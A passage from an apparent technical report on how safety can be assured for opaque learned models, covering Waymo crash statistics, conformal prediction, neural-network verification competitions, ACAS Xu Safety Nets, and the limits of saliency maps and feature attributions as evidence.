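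An explanation could contribute to this prior, for example by showing that a detector responds to body outlines. But it is hard to see how that could justify 90% confidence that the detector fails less than once in ten million hours. Explanations are probably better at lowering a prior, since an assessor who learned that a detector depended on pavement should lose confidence at once. For an ACAS Xu network, the lookup table is a better source of prior confidence than an explanation. For a car, assessors can place their prior confidence in a simple guard whose design they understand.

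### The driverless-car record

In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the zero-failure bound to driverless cars. The US road death rate was 1.09 per 100 million miles. A driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 mph. Estimating the fleet's death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles.

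Those distances looked out of reach at the time. By the end of June 2026, the robotaxi company Waymo had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reviews earlier comparisons with human drivers. Over 7.1 million miles, Kusano and colleagues found 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury and 55% fewer police-reported crashes than for human drivers. Their 2025 article in *Traffic Injury Prevention* covers 56.7 million miles and 11 crash types, with the largest reduction at intersections. Waymo has since applied the same approach to 220.6 million miles, up to March 2026, counting every crash regardless of fault.

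| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 156 | 863 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 66 | 371 | 82% | 77% to 86% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 50 | 94% | 82% to 99% |

The counts here are calculated from Waymo's published percentages and differences. The intervals account for chance variation in Waymo's crashes but not for uncertainty in the human rate. Waymo's cars also had six crashes that injured a pedestrian, compared with an expected 81. That result describes the whole system, including all its sensors and software, and was obtained without anyone having to explain a pedestrian detector.

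Researchers outside the company reach a similar conclusion. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) of the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) studied crashes serious enough that a reasonable person would have reported them to the police. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. Allowing for chance variation in a count of 64, the reduction could be anywhere from roughly 59% to 75%.

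Insurance claims data do not depend on which crashes people report to the police. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers. Compared only with people driving recent cars, the reductions were still 86% and 90%.

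#### Which severities the record settles

Waymo's cars clearly have fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the city streets where they operate. They also have fewer serious-injury crashes overall, but the size of that reduction is less certain because they have had only three such crashes.

The evidence on serious injuries in a single city can be very limited. Waymo (2026) recently added Atlanta to its data page and shows a 100% reduction there, because its cars had driven 5.4 million miles without a serious-injury crash. Human drivers would have had only about 1.2 such crashes over that distance, so a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have a 29% chance of having none.

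Waymo has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result on fatal crashes, so it does not report them as a separate category. At the national rate of a little over ten fatal crashes per billion miles, human drivers would have had about three in the 270 million miles its fleet has driven. To show a rate below one per billion miles, the fleet would need to drive three billion miles without a fatal crash, 11 times its total so far. Showing that it meets the airliner standard of one in a billion hours would take 90 billion miles at 30 mph.

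Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, so if every car were driverless, the fleet would cover 90 billion miles in ten days. Operating experience could therefore eventually provide even this evidence, but only after the public had been exposed to the risk.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that these comparisons also leave out freeways, where human drivers have 22% of their police-reported crashes, and that driverless cars often travel empty, so there are fewer people to injure. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and airbag crashes have fallen by about as much as injury crashes. That is a good defense of the overall reduction, but it does not address freeways or snow, which is rare in the cities where Waymo operates.

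### What a crash rate takes for granted

#### The operational profile

The operational profile is how often each kind of situation arises in actual use. Suppose a fleet has one crash per million hours by day and 100 per million hours at night. If night driving rises from 5% to 20% of its hours, its overall rate rises from about six to about 21 crashes per million hours, although the cars have not changed.

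Engineers who rely on tests must therefore draw them at random from an accurate operational profile. Bloomfield and Rushby stress that using the system "randomly" does not achieve this. Fleet data has the major advantage of following the real profile, because it comes from actual operation, but that profile changes when a company enters a new city or starts driving on freeways.

The comparison is fair only if the human drivers drive in similar conditions. Waymo weights the human crash rate by where in each city its cars drive, because the busiest districts have more crashes. It cannot yet adjust for time of day, because nobody records human mileage in enough detail.

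#### The scoring of outcomes

Someone also has to decide what counts as a failure. Teoh and colleagues removed duplicates from 1,692 federal crash reports, which left 977 incidents. They excluded about a quarter of these, for example because a human was driving or the car had only run over debris. At least two of the three researchers had to agree on how to classify each of the remaining 736 crashes. They judged that people would have reported only 22% of these crashes to the police.

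Human crash data have the opposite problem, because people report only about half of all crashes. Adjusting for this can change the results considerably. In San Francisco, Waymo calculates a 90% reduction in injury crashes, while IIHS found a 35% reduction in police-reportable crashes. The two figures cover different outcomes and periods, and only Waymo adjusts for where its cars drive within the city. Both favour the driverless cars, but they give a regulator very different estimates of the benefit.

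#### Changes to the software

A crash rate describes the software that was driving when the data was collected. Waymo combines the miles driven by all its software versions because analysing each version separately would leave too few crashes to study. The combined rate could therefore stay low for some time even if the newest version were worse.

Waymo drove about 50 million miles between April and June 2026, so a new version installed on every car could cover 20 million miles in around five weeks. If it had no serious-injury crashes in that time, the zero-failure bound would put its rate below 0.15 per million miles. The human rate in Waymo's comparison is 0.23, so five weeks without such a crash would show only that the new version's rate was at least a third lower.

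Engineers can carry some evidence over from one version of the software to the next. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes extensions of conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) that do this by assuming the new version is an improvement. Engineers still have to justify that assumption, because retraining a network to do better at one task can make it worse at another.

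Waymo, the operator with the strongest record, uses acceptance criteria and a safety case to decide whether each new version of its software is ready. It uses crash data later to check that process, so it does not treat operating experience as enough to approve new software.

### Guarantees from a sample of outputs

Other statistical methods examine the learned model by itself and need far less data than a fleet provides.

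#### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a model's single estimate into a range that contains the true value with a chosen probability. Suppose a network estimates the distance to a pedestrian. Engineers test it on nine images for which they know the true distance, and sort the errors in metres:

0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.1, 1.4, 2.0

If a tenth image comes from the same source, its error is equally likely to rank anywhere from smallest to largest among the ten, so there is an 80% chance that it is among the eight smallest and therefore no larger than 1.4 m. When the network estimates 30 m, the engineers can report a range of 28.6 to 31.4 m, and ranges of this kind will contain the true distance at least 80% of the time. This holds however the network works, though a poor network would produce wider ranges.

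The guarantee fails when the new image comes from different conditions. Suppose fog doubles every error. Only four of the nine errors (0.4, 0.6, 1.0 and 1.2 m) are now within 1.4 m, so the range contains the true distance about 44% of the time. The engineers would not know this unless they measured distances in fog.

Even in unchanged conditions, the 80% is an average. The ranges could be right for 82% of people standing up and for a much smaller share of people in wheelchairs. The separation theorem applies here too, because two models can have the same coverage on the calibration data and behave very differently elsewhere. Engineers would also need at least 999,999 calibration images to guarantee at most one miss in a million.

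#### A certificate for an opaque model

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, April 2026) proposes a way for regulators to certify opaque models. A public authority first sets an acceptable failure probability, δ, and the range of input changes that the model must tolerate, ε. The developer then estimates the failure rate with two existing tools, RoMA and gRoMA, which need only the model's outputs.

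RoMA takes an image that the network classifies correctly and makes many copies, each with small random changes. For each copy, it records the highest confidence that the network gives to any wrong answer. If these scores fit a normal distribution, either directly or after a mathematical transformation, RoMA uses the fitted curve to calculate how often the confidence in a wrong answer would exceed a set threshold. gRoMA averages the results over many images and adds a margin for sampling error.

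Levy and Perl report comparing RoMA with a program that can calculate the exact answer for the small ACAS Xu networks. RoMA's estimates were within 1% of the exact answer and took less than 16 minutes instead of hours. But an error of even a hundredth of 1% would be far too large for a limit of one in a billion.

They illustrate the scheme with an emergency brake and set δ at one in a billion per hour, but they report no measured failure rate. Their formula for the margin, Hoeffding's inequality, shows how far away such a certificate would be. For 99% confidence and a margin of m, the number of images needed is:

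n = ln(100)/(2m²)

This is 2.3 million images if m is one in 1,000, and 2.3 billion billion if m is one in a billion. Testing the larger number would take 73,000 years at a million images a second. RoMA's fitted curve does not avoid this, because gRoMA still needs the margin. The curve's fit is also hardest to check at its extreme end.

The method has two further problems at any failure rate. It starts only from images that the network gets right, so it does not count pedestrians the network misses in the original images. It also measures failures per altered image, and converting these to failures per hour raises the same difficulty as in the SMIRK safety case.

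Levy and Perl state that the certificate becomes invalid if conditions move outside the tested range, and that each significant update needs a new one. The test is automatic, so it is easy to repeat. The scheme could be useful for modest failure rates, particularly because it requires a regulator to state the acceptable rate in advance. It does not address explainability.

### Drugs and licensed drivers

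It seems inconsistent to require that a neural network be explainable when people already trust some things that nobody can fully explain. Doctors had prescribed aspirin for some 70 years when John Vane worked out in 1971 how it relieves pain. Drug regulators still accept a good trial as evidence that a drug works when its mechanism is unknown. Examiners license drivers after watching them drive, without knowing how a driver's brain recognises pedestrians.

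The drug comparison is a fair reply to the claim that confidence always requires an explanation, but drug trials establish much weaker limits on risk than aviation requires. If 3,000 people take a drug and none has a particular side effect, the zero-failure bound shows only that the side effect affects fewer than about one person in 1,000. Rarer side effects often emerge after approval, when many more people take the drug. Patients accept that risk because they expect to benefit, and they can usually refuse, whereas pedestrians have not agreed to take part in a trial of a car. A drug also stays chemically the same after its trial, but a software update can change the model that engineers tested.

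A driving test is even weaker evidence by itself. If a candidate drives for 40 minutes without a dangerous error, the zero-failure bound shows only that such errors happen less than once every 13 minutes. Examiners accept so short a test because they already know, from long experience of other people, that someone who can drive around town can also recognise a person in a wheelchair and does not want to die in a crash. A network that passes the same test may lack abilities that every human candidate has.

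Supporters of driverless cars can answer that they no longer need the driving test. Waymo estimates that its cars have driven for more than 300 human lifetimes, which is much better evidence than any examiner has about a new driver. This answer is convincing for injury crashes on familiar streets. But cars with the same software share its faults, whereas human drivers make mistakes largely independently of one another. A person who misreads a new kind of road sign endangers the people nearby, but a faulty update could cause every car in the fleet to make that mistake on the same day.

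## Whether a model can be proved safe without being understood

Evidence from a fleet is limited to situations the fleet has met, but formal verification can also cover situations that have never arisen. A program tries to prove that a network's output has a chosen property for every input in a chosen set, and nobody has to interpret the network's weights.

### How a proof works

Many networks use a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. Take a tiny network whose two inputs, a and b, each lie between 0 and 1, and whose output is:

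y = ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a)

Suppose that y must never exceed 1. No number of tests can establish this, because there are infinitely many possible inputs.

The simplest method computes the range of each part separately. Since a − b lies between −1 and 1, each ReLU lies between 0 and 1, so their sum is at most 2. This bound is correct but too loose, because the method doesn't account for the two terms never both being positive.

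Splitting the problem into two cases solves this. If a ≥ b, the second term is zero and y = a − b, which is at most 1. If a < b, the first term is zero and y = b − a, which is also at most 1. The two cases cover every input, so the proof is complete.

A third method replaces each ReLU with a straight line that never falls below it. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2. Adding the two lines gives:

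(a − b + 1)/2 + (b − a + 1)/2 = 1

Here a and b cancel, so the bound is 1 without any splitting. If the requirement had been that y never exceeds 0.9, a program would have found a counterexample, such as a = 1 and b = 0. The network computes the distance between a and b, but none of these methods uses that fact.

Proving a property of a network with 300 ReLU units could require checking up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, a number with 91 digits. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) explain in *Closing the Loop* that current tools therefore calculate straight-line bounds first and split the problem into cases only where those bounds are too loose. Graphics processors can handle many cases at once. If the tool runs out of time, the engineers have neither a proof nor a counterexample.

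*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) notes that engineers can also verify other kinds of model, such as decision trees. Some engineers extract a tree from a network in order to verify the tree.

### ACAS Xu, from days to seconds

Reluplex (2017) tested ten properties of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks. One property is that a network must not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close, directly ahead and flying towards it. Researchers now use a standard set of 186 checks, with four properties applied to all 45 networks and six to one network each. The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

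These checks are now easy. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools settled all 186 checks within a limit of 116 seconds each, many in a few seconds. The property held in 139 cases. In the other 47, the tools found a specific situation in which the network violated it.

A network that passes its checks can still give bad advice in situations the checks do not cover. None of the ten properties requires a network to match the lookup table everywhere, so satisfying all ten does not rule out the frequent disagreements over turns that Boniol and colleagues found.

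### Larger networks

Thirteen tools entered the 2026 competition. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 checks in the main track (94%), proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. Its results varied considerably between tasks.

| Task | Parameters | Checks | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
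| Estimating the remaining life of an aircraft part | 60,000 to 262,000 | 62 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Classifying images with small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Recognising traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Classifying images (Tiny ImageNet) | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Classifying images (VGG16) | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Whether a proof succeeds depends on more than the network's size. The largest network in the table passed all 18 of its checks, partly because some of them allowed only a single pixel to change. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller, but they contain functions harder to bound tightly than ReLU. These rates also do not predict how often a tool would succeed on a new system, because the people who contributed the checks often removed the easy ones.

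A proof's reliability also depends on the program that produced it. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to support a claimed violation with a valid counterexample. The winner made one such error. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer checks, far more than any competitor, but it gave ten wrong answers on other tasks. The designers of the transformer checks had also removed nearly all cases with known counterexamples, so a tool that answered "proved" every time would also have scored 100% on those checks.

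The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108 checks with no wrong answers. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool. Ladner and colleagues want future tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check. An assessor could then accept a proof without trusting the verification tool or the people or AI that wrote the tool.

A smaller gap remains between the verified network and the deployed one, because many verification tools assume exact arithmetic, while computers round numbers. An output proved to be just below a limit could therefore end up just above it on real hardware.

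### Proofs about a moving system

A car can leave its lane even if each steering command looks reasonable. To prove that it stays in the lane, engineers have to consider the network and the car together over many steps, since each command changes the car's position and therefore the network's next input. This is called closed-loop verification.

Suppose a car starts between 0 and 1 m to the right of the lane's centre, and at every step the network moves it halfway back to the centre. If a tool calculates the range of positions and the range of corrections separately, it doesn't track which correction belongs to which position. It then allows for impossible combinations, such as a car at the centre receiving the correction meant for a car 1 m away.

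| Step | Actual range of positions | Range from separate bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 to 1 m | 0 to 1 m |
| 1 | 0 to 0.5 m | −0.5 to 1 m |
| 2 | 0 to 0.25 m | −1 to 1.25 m |
| 3 | 0 to 0.125 m | −1.625 to 1.75 m |

If the car may stray up to 1.5 m from the centre, the proof fails at the third step, although the real car is almost back at the centre by then.

Akinwande and colleagues address this by putting straight-line bounds on the physics as well as the network, so their tool can track the connection from step to step. When the bounds are too loose, the tool can split either the network's units or the range of physical states. They report significant improvements over earlier tools, but write that the best existing tools "do not yet handle the network sizes and nonlinear dynamics of autonomy applications". Fewer tools also compete on this problem, and Sasaki (2026) reports that four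 took part in that year's closed-loop competition, which had 12 benchmarks.

Another approach is to prove safety with a certificate, such as the control barrier functions used in guards. If the certificate satisfies certain conditions in every relevant state, the system can never enter an unsafe state. The certificate can be a neural network. VNN-COMP included 12 checks of this kind, on control tasks with two to six state variables and networks of 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. Six certificates were valid and six were not.

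The computation needed to check a certificate can rise exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 grid points per variable, two variables give 10,000 combinations and six give a trillion. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, therefore check only the states that the system could reach in the near future, and repeat the check as the system runs. If the check fails, a backup can take over before the system leaves the region where the certificate is valid. They tried this on a simulated satellite rendezvous. Their monitor doesn't need access to the controller's weights, but it needs reliable information about the satellite's current state and a correct estimate of where the satellite could go next.

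Any closed-loop proof depends on its description of the physics. In another set of VNN-COMP checks, tools proved the stability of a drone's controller in 68 of 80 cases and found counterexamples in the other 12. A small neural network modeled the drone's motion, so the 68 proofs apply to the real drone only as far as that network is accurate.

### Correcting a network with a table

Engineers can require an ACAS Xu network to match the lookup table at every grid point, instead of proving ten selected properties of the network. Christensen and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, showed how to do this in August 2026 with a design called a Safety Net. They train a network to imitate the table and compare the two at each point. Wherever the network is wrong, they store the correct advisory in a smaller table. When the system runs, it checks the smaller table first and uses the network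 only if it finds no entry.

The correction table makes the result correct at every grid point, however poor the network is. A worse network only makes the table larger. This is perhaps the clearest case in which engineers can show that an opaque model is correct without explaining it, although they do so by exhaustive comparison and don't prove anything about the network's weights.

Christensen and colleagues tested the design on simplified, open-source versions of two collision-avoidance systems. The horizontal one advises turns, and the vertical one advises climbs and descents.

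| | Horizontal system | Vertical system |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Hidden layers in each network | 3 layers of 100 units | 5 layers of 100 units |
| Grid points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Average agreement before correction | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.2 MiB | 1.4 MiB |
| Size of the correction table | 1.5 MiB | 221.4 MiB |
| Total size | 4.8 MiB | 222.8 MiB |

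Among the tested networks with two to seven hidden layers and 25 to 200 units per layer, those with three to five layers of 50 to 100 units worked best. Larger networks did not reliably make fewer errors.

They compare these totals with the 4 GiB that a full collision-avoidance table would need, which gives reductions by factors of about 860 and 18. This comparison is misleading because the full table covers far more situations than the simplified systems do. The horizontal system has about 2.2 million grid points and the vertical one about 36 million. Storing a one-byte advisory for each point would take about 2 MiB and 35 MiB, less than the Safety Nets take. Christensen and colleagues estimate that more compact storage would shrink the vertical system to about 20 MiB, but caution that a full-scale system would be considerably larger. The study therefore shows how to correct an imperfect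 network, but not that the corrected network takes less memory than an efficiently stored table.

#### Between the grid points

A network can be right at every grid point and wrong in between. Consider a network with one input, x, and this output:

10·ReLU(x − 0.4) − 20·ReLU(x − 0.5) + 10·ReLU(x − 0.6)

The network outputs 0 at x = 0 and x = 1, but 1 at x = 0.5. If the correct output is always 0 and the only grid points are x = 0 and x = 1, the network passes every comparison. An attempt to prove the output correct for all x from 0 to 1 would fail and reveal the error.

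The German Safety Net avoids this danger by rounding each situation to the nearest grid point before it uses the network. But the best advisory at the grid point may not be the best one for the actual situation. The horizontal system has 41 values for the other aircraft's bearing. If these are evenly spaced, they are 9 degrees apart and rounding can shift the bearing by up to 4.5 degrees. For an aircraft 20,000 feet away, that is a sideways error of almost 1,600 feet.

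An earlier Safety Net by Damour and colleagues (2021) covers the space between grid points. According to Christensen and colleagues, Damour's team divided the situations into 304,000 boxes and used verification tools to try to prove that the network's advice was consistent with the table throughout each box. Any box without a proof went into the correction table. The two best networks agreed with the table in 95.4% and 95.8% of cases, which is lower than the German figures, but the test was stricter. To keep the problem manageable, the team considered only one value for the time until vertical separation is lost and one speed for each aircraft.

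Whether following the advice keeps aircraft apart is a closed-loop property, which other researchers have proved for early versions of these simplified systems.

### What engineers can prove about a pedestrian detector

For a camera-based detector, engineers usually prove a more limited property called robustness. They take an image whose correct label they know and prove that the output stays the same as long as no pixel value changes by more than a small amount, ε. In the vision-transformer checks, ε was 1/255 of the brightness range.

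VNN-COMP's closest benchmark to pedestrian detection used a simplified version of the object detector YOLO. Each case tested whether the network would keep detecting the same object, with enough confidence, under every permitted change to the image. The winner proved this in 66 of 72 cases. The images were only 52 by 52 pixels, and SMIRK's images contain about 133 times as many pixel values.

Such a proof would not reveal that Detector B, the invented detector, depends on pavement, because small changes in brightness never remove the pavement from an image. Engineers could prove the detector robust on every test image it got right, and it would still miss 80% of pedestrians on roads without pavement. A network that misses a pedestrian can also be robust, since it may keep missing that pedestrian under every small change to the image.

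Even robustness is hard to achieve. For one set of checks, Konstantin Kaulen trained image classifiers so that their robustness would be easier to prove. The results below are for the narrower of the two networks at each setting, tested on 10,000 images.

| Images and permitted change | Correct | Correct and provably robust |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2 steps of 255 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 steps of 255 | 57.2% | 35.5% |
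| Tiny ImageNet, 1 step of 255 | 41.2% | 27.8% |

Ordinary networks can classify well over 90% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, so getting these proofs means giving up considerable accuracy. A less accurate pedestrian detector might be more dangerous overall, even if it is certified robust.

Engineers can also check a network against physical changes instead of arbitrary pixel changes. In a set of checks called MetaRoom, the camera moves or turns slightly in a room, and the network must still recognise the object in view. The winner proved this in 93 of 100 cases. But the movements are tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre, so a proof for a moving car would have to cover changes many thousands of times larger.

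#### Describing images with a few numbers

Engineers can use image generators to state requirements about what an image shows. A generator is a network that turns a few numbers into a picture. Engineers connect it to the network they want to verify and treat the two as a single network. They can then write the specification in terms of the generator's inputs, some of which have a clear meaning.

In one set of VNN-COMP checks, a generator network produces a picture from the distance to a vehicle ahead and four other numbers that vary the scene. A second network estimates the distance from the picture, and its estimate must stay close to the original distance. The requirement can therefore be about distance instead of thousands of pixels, and the verification tool has to consider only five inputs. The combined networks had up to 68 million parameters. The winning tool proved that the requirement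 held in 8 of the 21 cases, found counterexamples in 12 and left one unresolved.

In another set, the generator produces runway-camera images from an aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that represent changes in the environment. A controller then steers the aircraft along the taxiway. In 59 of 60 cases, the winner proved that the controller stayed close to a simple mathematical approximation of its behaviour.

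These proofs cover only the pictures that the generator can make. If it never produces a picture of a person in a wheelchair, the proofs don't cover that case. It might also produce the wrong picture for a given distance, which would make the specification wrong. Engineers would have to check by experiment how well the generated pictures represent what a real camera sees, and two numbers are unlikely to represent every change in weather, light and dirt on the lens. In the vehicle example, the generator and the network that estimates distance were also trained together, so they may be more consistent with each other than either is with real camera images.

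#### Writing the specification in human concepts

Zheng and colleagues propose writing specifications at a higher level, because safety requirements concern objects and the relations between them, not pixels. They want perception to produce a "symbolic world model", an explicit description of the scene that might include a pedestrian, a crossing and the distance between them. Engineers could then prove that the rest of the system responds safely to any scene described this way.

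Each component would also have a contract that states its assumptions, such as the weather and sensor quality, and the properties its output should have if those assumptions hold. A contract makes it easier to see which claims still need evidence, but it cannot ensure that the perception network satisfies it. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that perception errors will carry over into the scene description, just as they cause errors in a braking guard.

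Engineers might try to bridge this gap by looking for human concepts inside the perception network. For example, they could require the network to report a pedestrian whenever its internal activity represents a person. A verification tool could check this rule, but somebody would first have to establish which activity represents a person and whether it does so for all people. This kind of specification therefore depends on explaining the model. It would also miss any pedestrian whose image didn't produce that activity.

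### Whether people can check the specification

A proof is useful only if it proves the property people want, and somebody has to judge whether it does. Researchers often assume that people can judge this because a specification in formal logic is short and exact. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested this assumption at MIT Lincoln Laboratory. The title refers to signal temporal logic, a language for rules about what must always or eventually happen, and when.

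They recruited 62 adults and classed 13 as familiar with formal methods, mathematical techniques for specifying and verifying systems. Participants saw a game of capture the flag on a grid, in which the blue team had to reach the flag and bring it home while avoiding stationary red players. They then read a specification and judged whether every plan that satisfied it would win. For example, a specification requiring blue to avoid the red players and eventually reach the flag does not guarantee a win, because blue might never bring the flag home.

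Each participant judged 30 specifications from a set of 60. They could answer that the specification was valid, that no plan could satisfy it, or that it allowed a plan that would lose. They were right 45% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing would have scored 33%, and answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%, because half of the specifications were valid.

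Participants were usually right about valid specifications, but when a specification allowed blue to lose, they were wrong more often than right, which should worry safety engineers. Siu and colleagues suspect that many people stopped once they found one winning plan, without considering the other plans the specification allowed.

Putting the formulas into English or drawing them as decision trees made no significant difference to accuracy, although participants preferred the English. People who knew formal methods did somewhat better, but they were about equally confident whether they were right or wrong. Siu and colleagues also reviewed 25 papers that described formal specifications as interpretable, and found none that had tested this with people other than the authors.

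In a 2024 follow-up, the same laboratory tested whether more active practice would help. Some participants worked through examples themselves, some also received feedback, and others did neither. Average accuracy was 65%, with no significant difference between the groups.

Neither experiment involved professionals checking a system they knew, with time to use software tools and consult colleagues. Engineers who validate braking rules for a living would probably do better than volunteers judging an unfamiliar game. However, real specifications can be much longer than those in the experiments, which had at most 49 symbols. The results are good evidence that people can misunderstand even a short specification, but they do not show how often safety engineers do so.

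People can test a specification against what they want, which is an important advantage over a network's weights. Siu and colleagues suggest showing people examples of the behaviour a specification allows, and asking them to choose between several specifications instead of approving one. A program could also search for the most surprising behaviour that satisfies the specification. In the game, it might find a plan in which blue picks up the flag and then stands still, which would reveal the missing rule.

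Proof therefore moves much of the need for understanding from the model to the specification, but engineers do not have to understand every entry in that specification. Nobody has read all of the roughly 450 million entries in the ACAS Xu tables. Designers calculated them from a description of how aircraft move and scores for different outcomes. People can examine both, then simulate encounters to see whether the advice works. For a pedestrian detector, engineers have no comparable description from which to calculate the right answer for every image.

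## Whether explanations of opaque models are accurate enough to serve as evidence

Nobody can write such a description for camera images, so an assessor may hope to learn from an explanation what a pedestrian detector responds to. To count as evidence, the explanation would have to be faithful to the network and stable, meaning that it stays the same when nothing relevant has changed. Its readers would also have to interpret it correctly, and it would have to reveal faults that ordinary tests miss, because otherwise the tests would be enough.

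### Saliency maps that ignore the model

Some saliency methods would produce much the same map for a network that had learned nothing, so a map that highlights a pedestrian's outline does not establish that the detector used the outline to find the pedestrian. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced two tests for detecting such methods.

The first test replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working backwards, and recomputes the saliency map after each step. A network with random weights recognises nothing, so a faithful map should change substantially. The second test shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a new network until it gets more than 95% of the shuffled labels right. The network can do this only by memorising the labels, and it does no better than guessing on new images. If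 its maps resemble those of a network trained on the correct labels, the maps cannot show what the correctly trained network learned about the connection between images and labels.

Two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, failed because their maps did not change however many layers the researchers randomised. The maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks outlines without training. Plain gradients passed, as did GradCAM, which highlights regions using the network's last convolutional layer.

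The result was mixed for integrated gradients and for a simpler method that multiplies each pixel's value by its gradient. An invented image with four pixels shows why:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel value | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient in the trained network | 3 | −2 | 5 | −4 |
| Gradient in a random network | −1 | 4 | −3 | 6 |
| Map for the trained network | 0 | 0 | 5 | −4 |
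| Map for the random network | 0 | 0 | −3 | 6 |

Both maps highlight pixels 3 and 4 only because the other two are black. The signs differ, but a reader will not notice if the maps show only the size of each value. Adebayo and colleagues could still make out a bird in some maps after randomising several blocks of the network.

A method that passes both tests depends on the model in some way but may still describe it incorrectly. The tests are therefore better for rejecting methods than for approving them. They are easy to run, and *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) adapts them to object detectors, so an assessor could reasonably require them for a pedestrian detector.

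### Attributions that fit opposite behaviours

SHAP and integrated gradients give each feature of an input a score. Both methods satisfy completeness, which means that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output for that input and its output for a reference input, or its average output over many reference inputs. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that completeness can make the scores useless for predicting how the model's output changes when a feature changes.

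Suppose that three detectors' confidence depends only on an image's brightness, which ranges from 0 to 1, and that the reference is a black image. Because brightness is the only feature, completeness requires its score to equal the detector's confidence for the image minus its confidence for the black image.

| | Confidence at brightness 0 | At 0.8 (the image) | At 0.9 | Score for brightness | Effect of brightening the image |
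|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector X | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | +0.4 | Confidence falls |
| Detector Y | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.65 | +0.4 | Confidence rises |
| Detector Z | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 | Confidence falls |

Detector X is most confident at medium brightness and loses confidence above that because of glare. An engineer who read its score of +0.4 as "brighter is better" would be wrong, although the same reading would be right for Detector Y. Detector Z loses as much confidence as Detector X, even though its score of zero suggests that brightness doesn't matter. The plain gradient at 0.8 has the right sign for all three, but it describes only small changes.

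Bilodeau and colleagues show that such cases exist for any method that is complete and linear. A method is linear if, whenever a model just adds up a separate contribution from each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own contribution. The proof covers neural networks and any other class of models flexible enough to include simple piecewise-linear functions. No rule for reading the scores can therefore guarantee better results than guessing. If a rule has at least an 80% chance of flagging any model that depends on a feature, it also has at least an 80% chance of flagging some model that ignores the feature.

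This is a worst-case result, and trained networks might behave better than the ones in the proof. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained networks on eight standard datasets and checked whether the scores showed which way an output would move when a feature changed, and whether it would respond at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing on both questions. Plain gradients and LIME could do better on simple tabular data, but on images every method was about as good as guessing. The image tests may understate what an assessor can learn from a saliency map, because predicting the effect of a single pixel is harder than predicting the effect of a whole region such as the pavement.

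One recommendation is to define a question about a feature precisely, then answer it by changing that feature and running the model many times. An engineer who does this is testing the model and no longer needs a feature attribution.

### Explanations that change with retraining

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete all at once. "Complete" here means that the ranking places every feature above or below every other.

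For example, suppose a car has two cameras that give almost the same picture. Two training runs may produce equally accurate networks, one that relies on the left camera and one that relies on the right. A faithful ranking of the cameras by importance has to differ between the two networks, so it is not stable. If the ranking stays the same, it is wrong about at least one network. Ranking the cameras as tied avoids this problem but leaves the ranking incomplete.

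An assessor can often accept a tie, since it may be enough to know that the network relies on one camera or the other. But neighbouring pixels are also strongly correlated, and developers retrain their networks for many updates. Explanations may therefore change between versions even if the car drives equally well, so a change alone would not indicate a fault. Shakhovska and colleagues found that compressing a model could also make it fail their explanation certificate.

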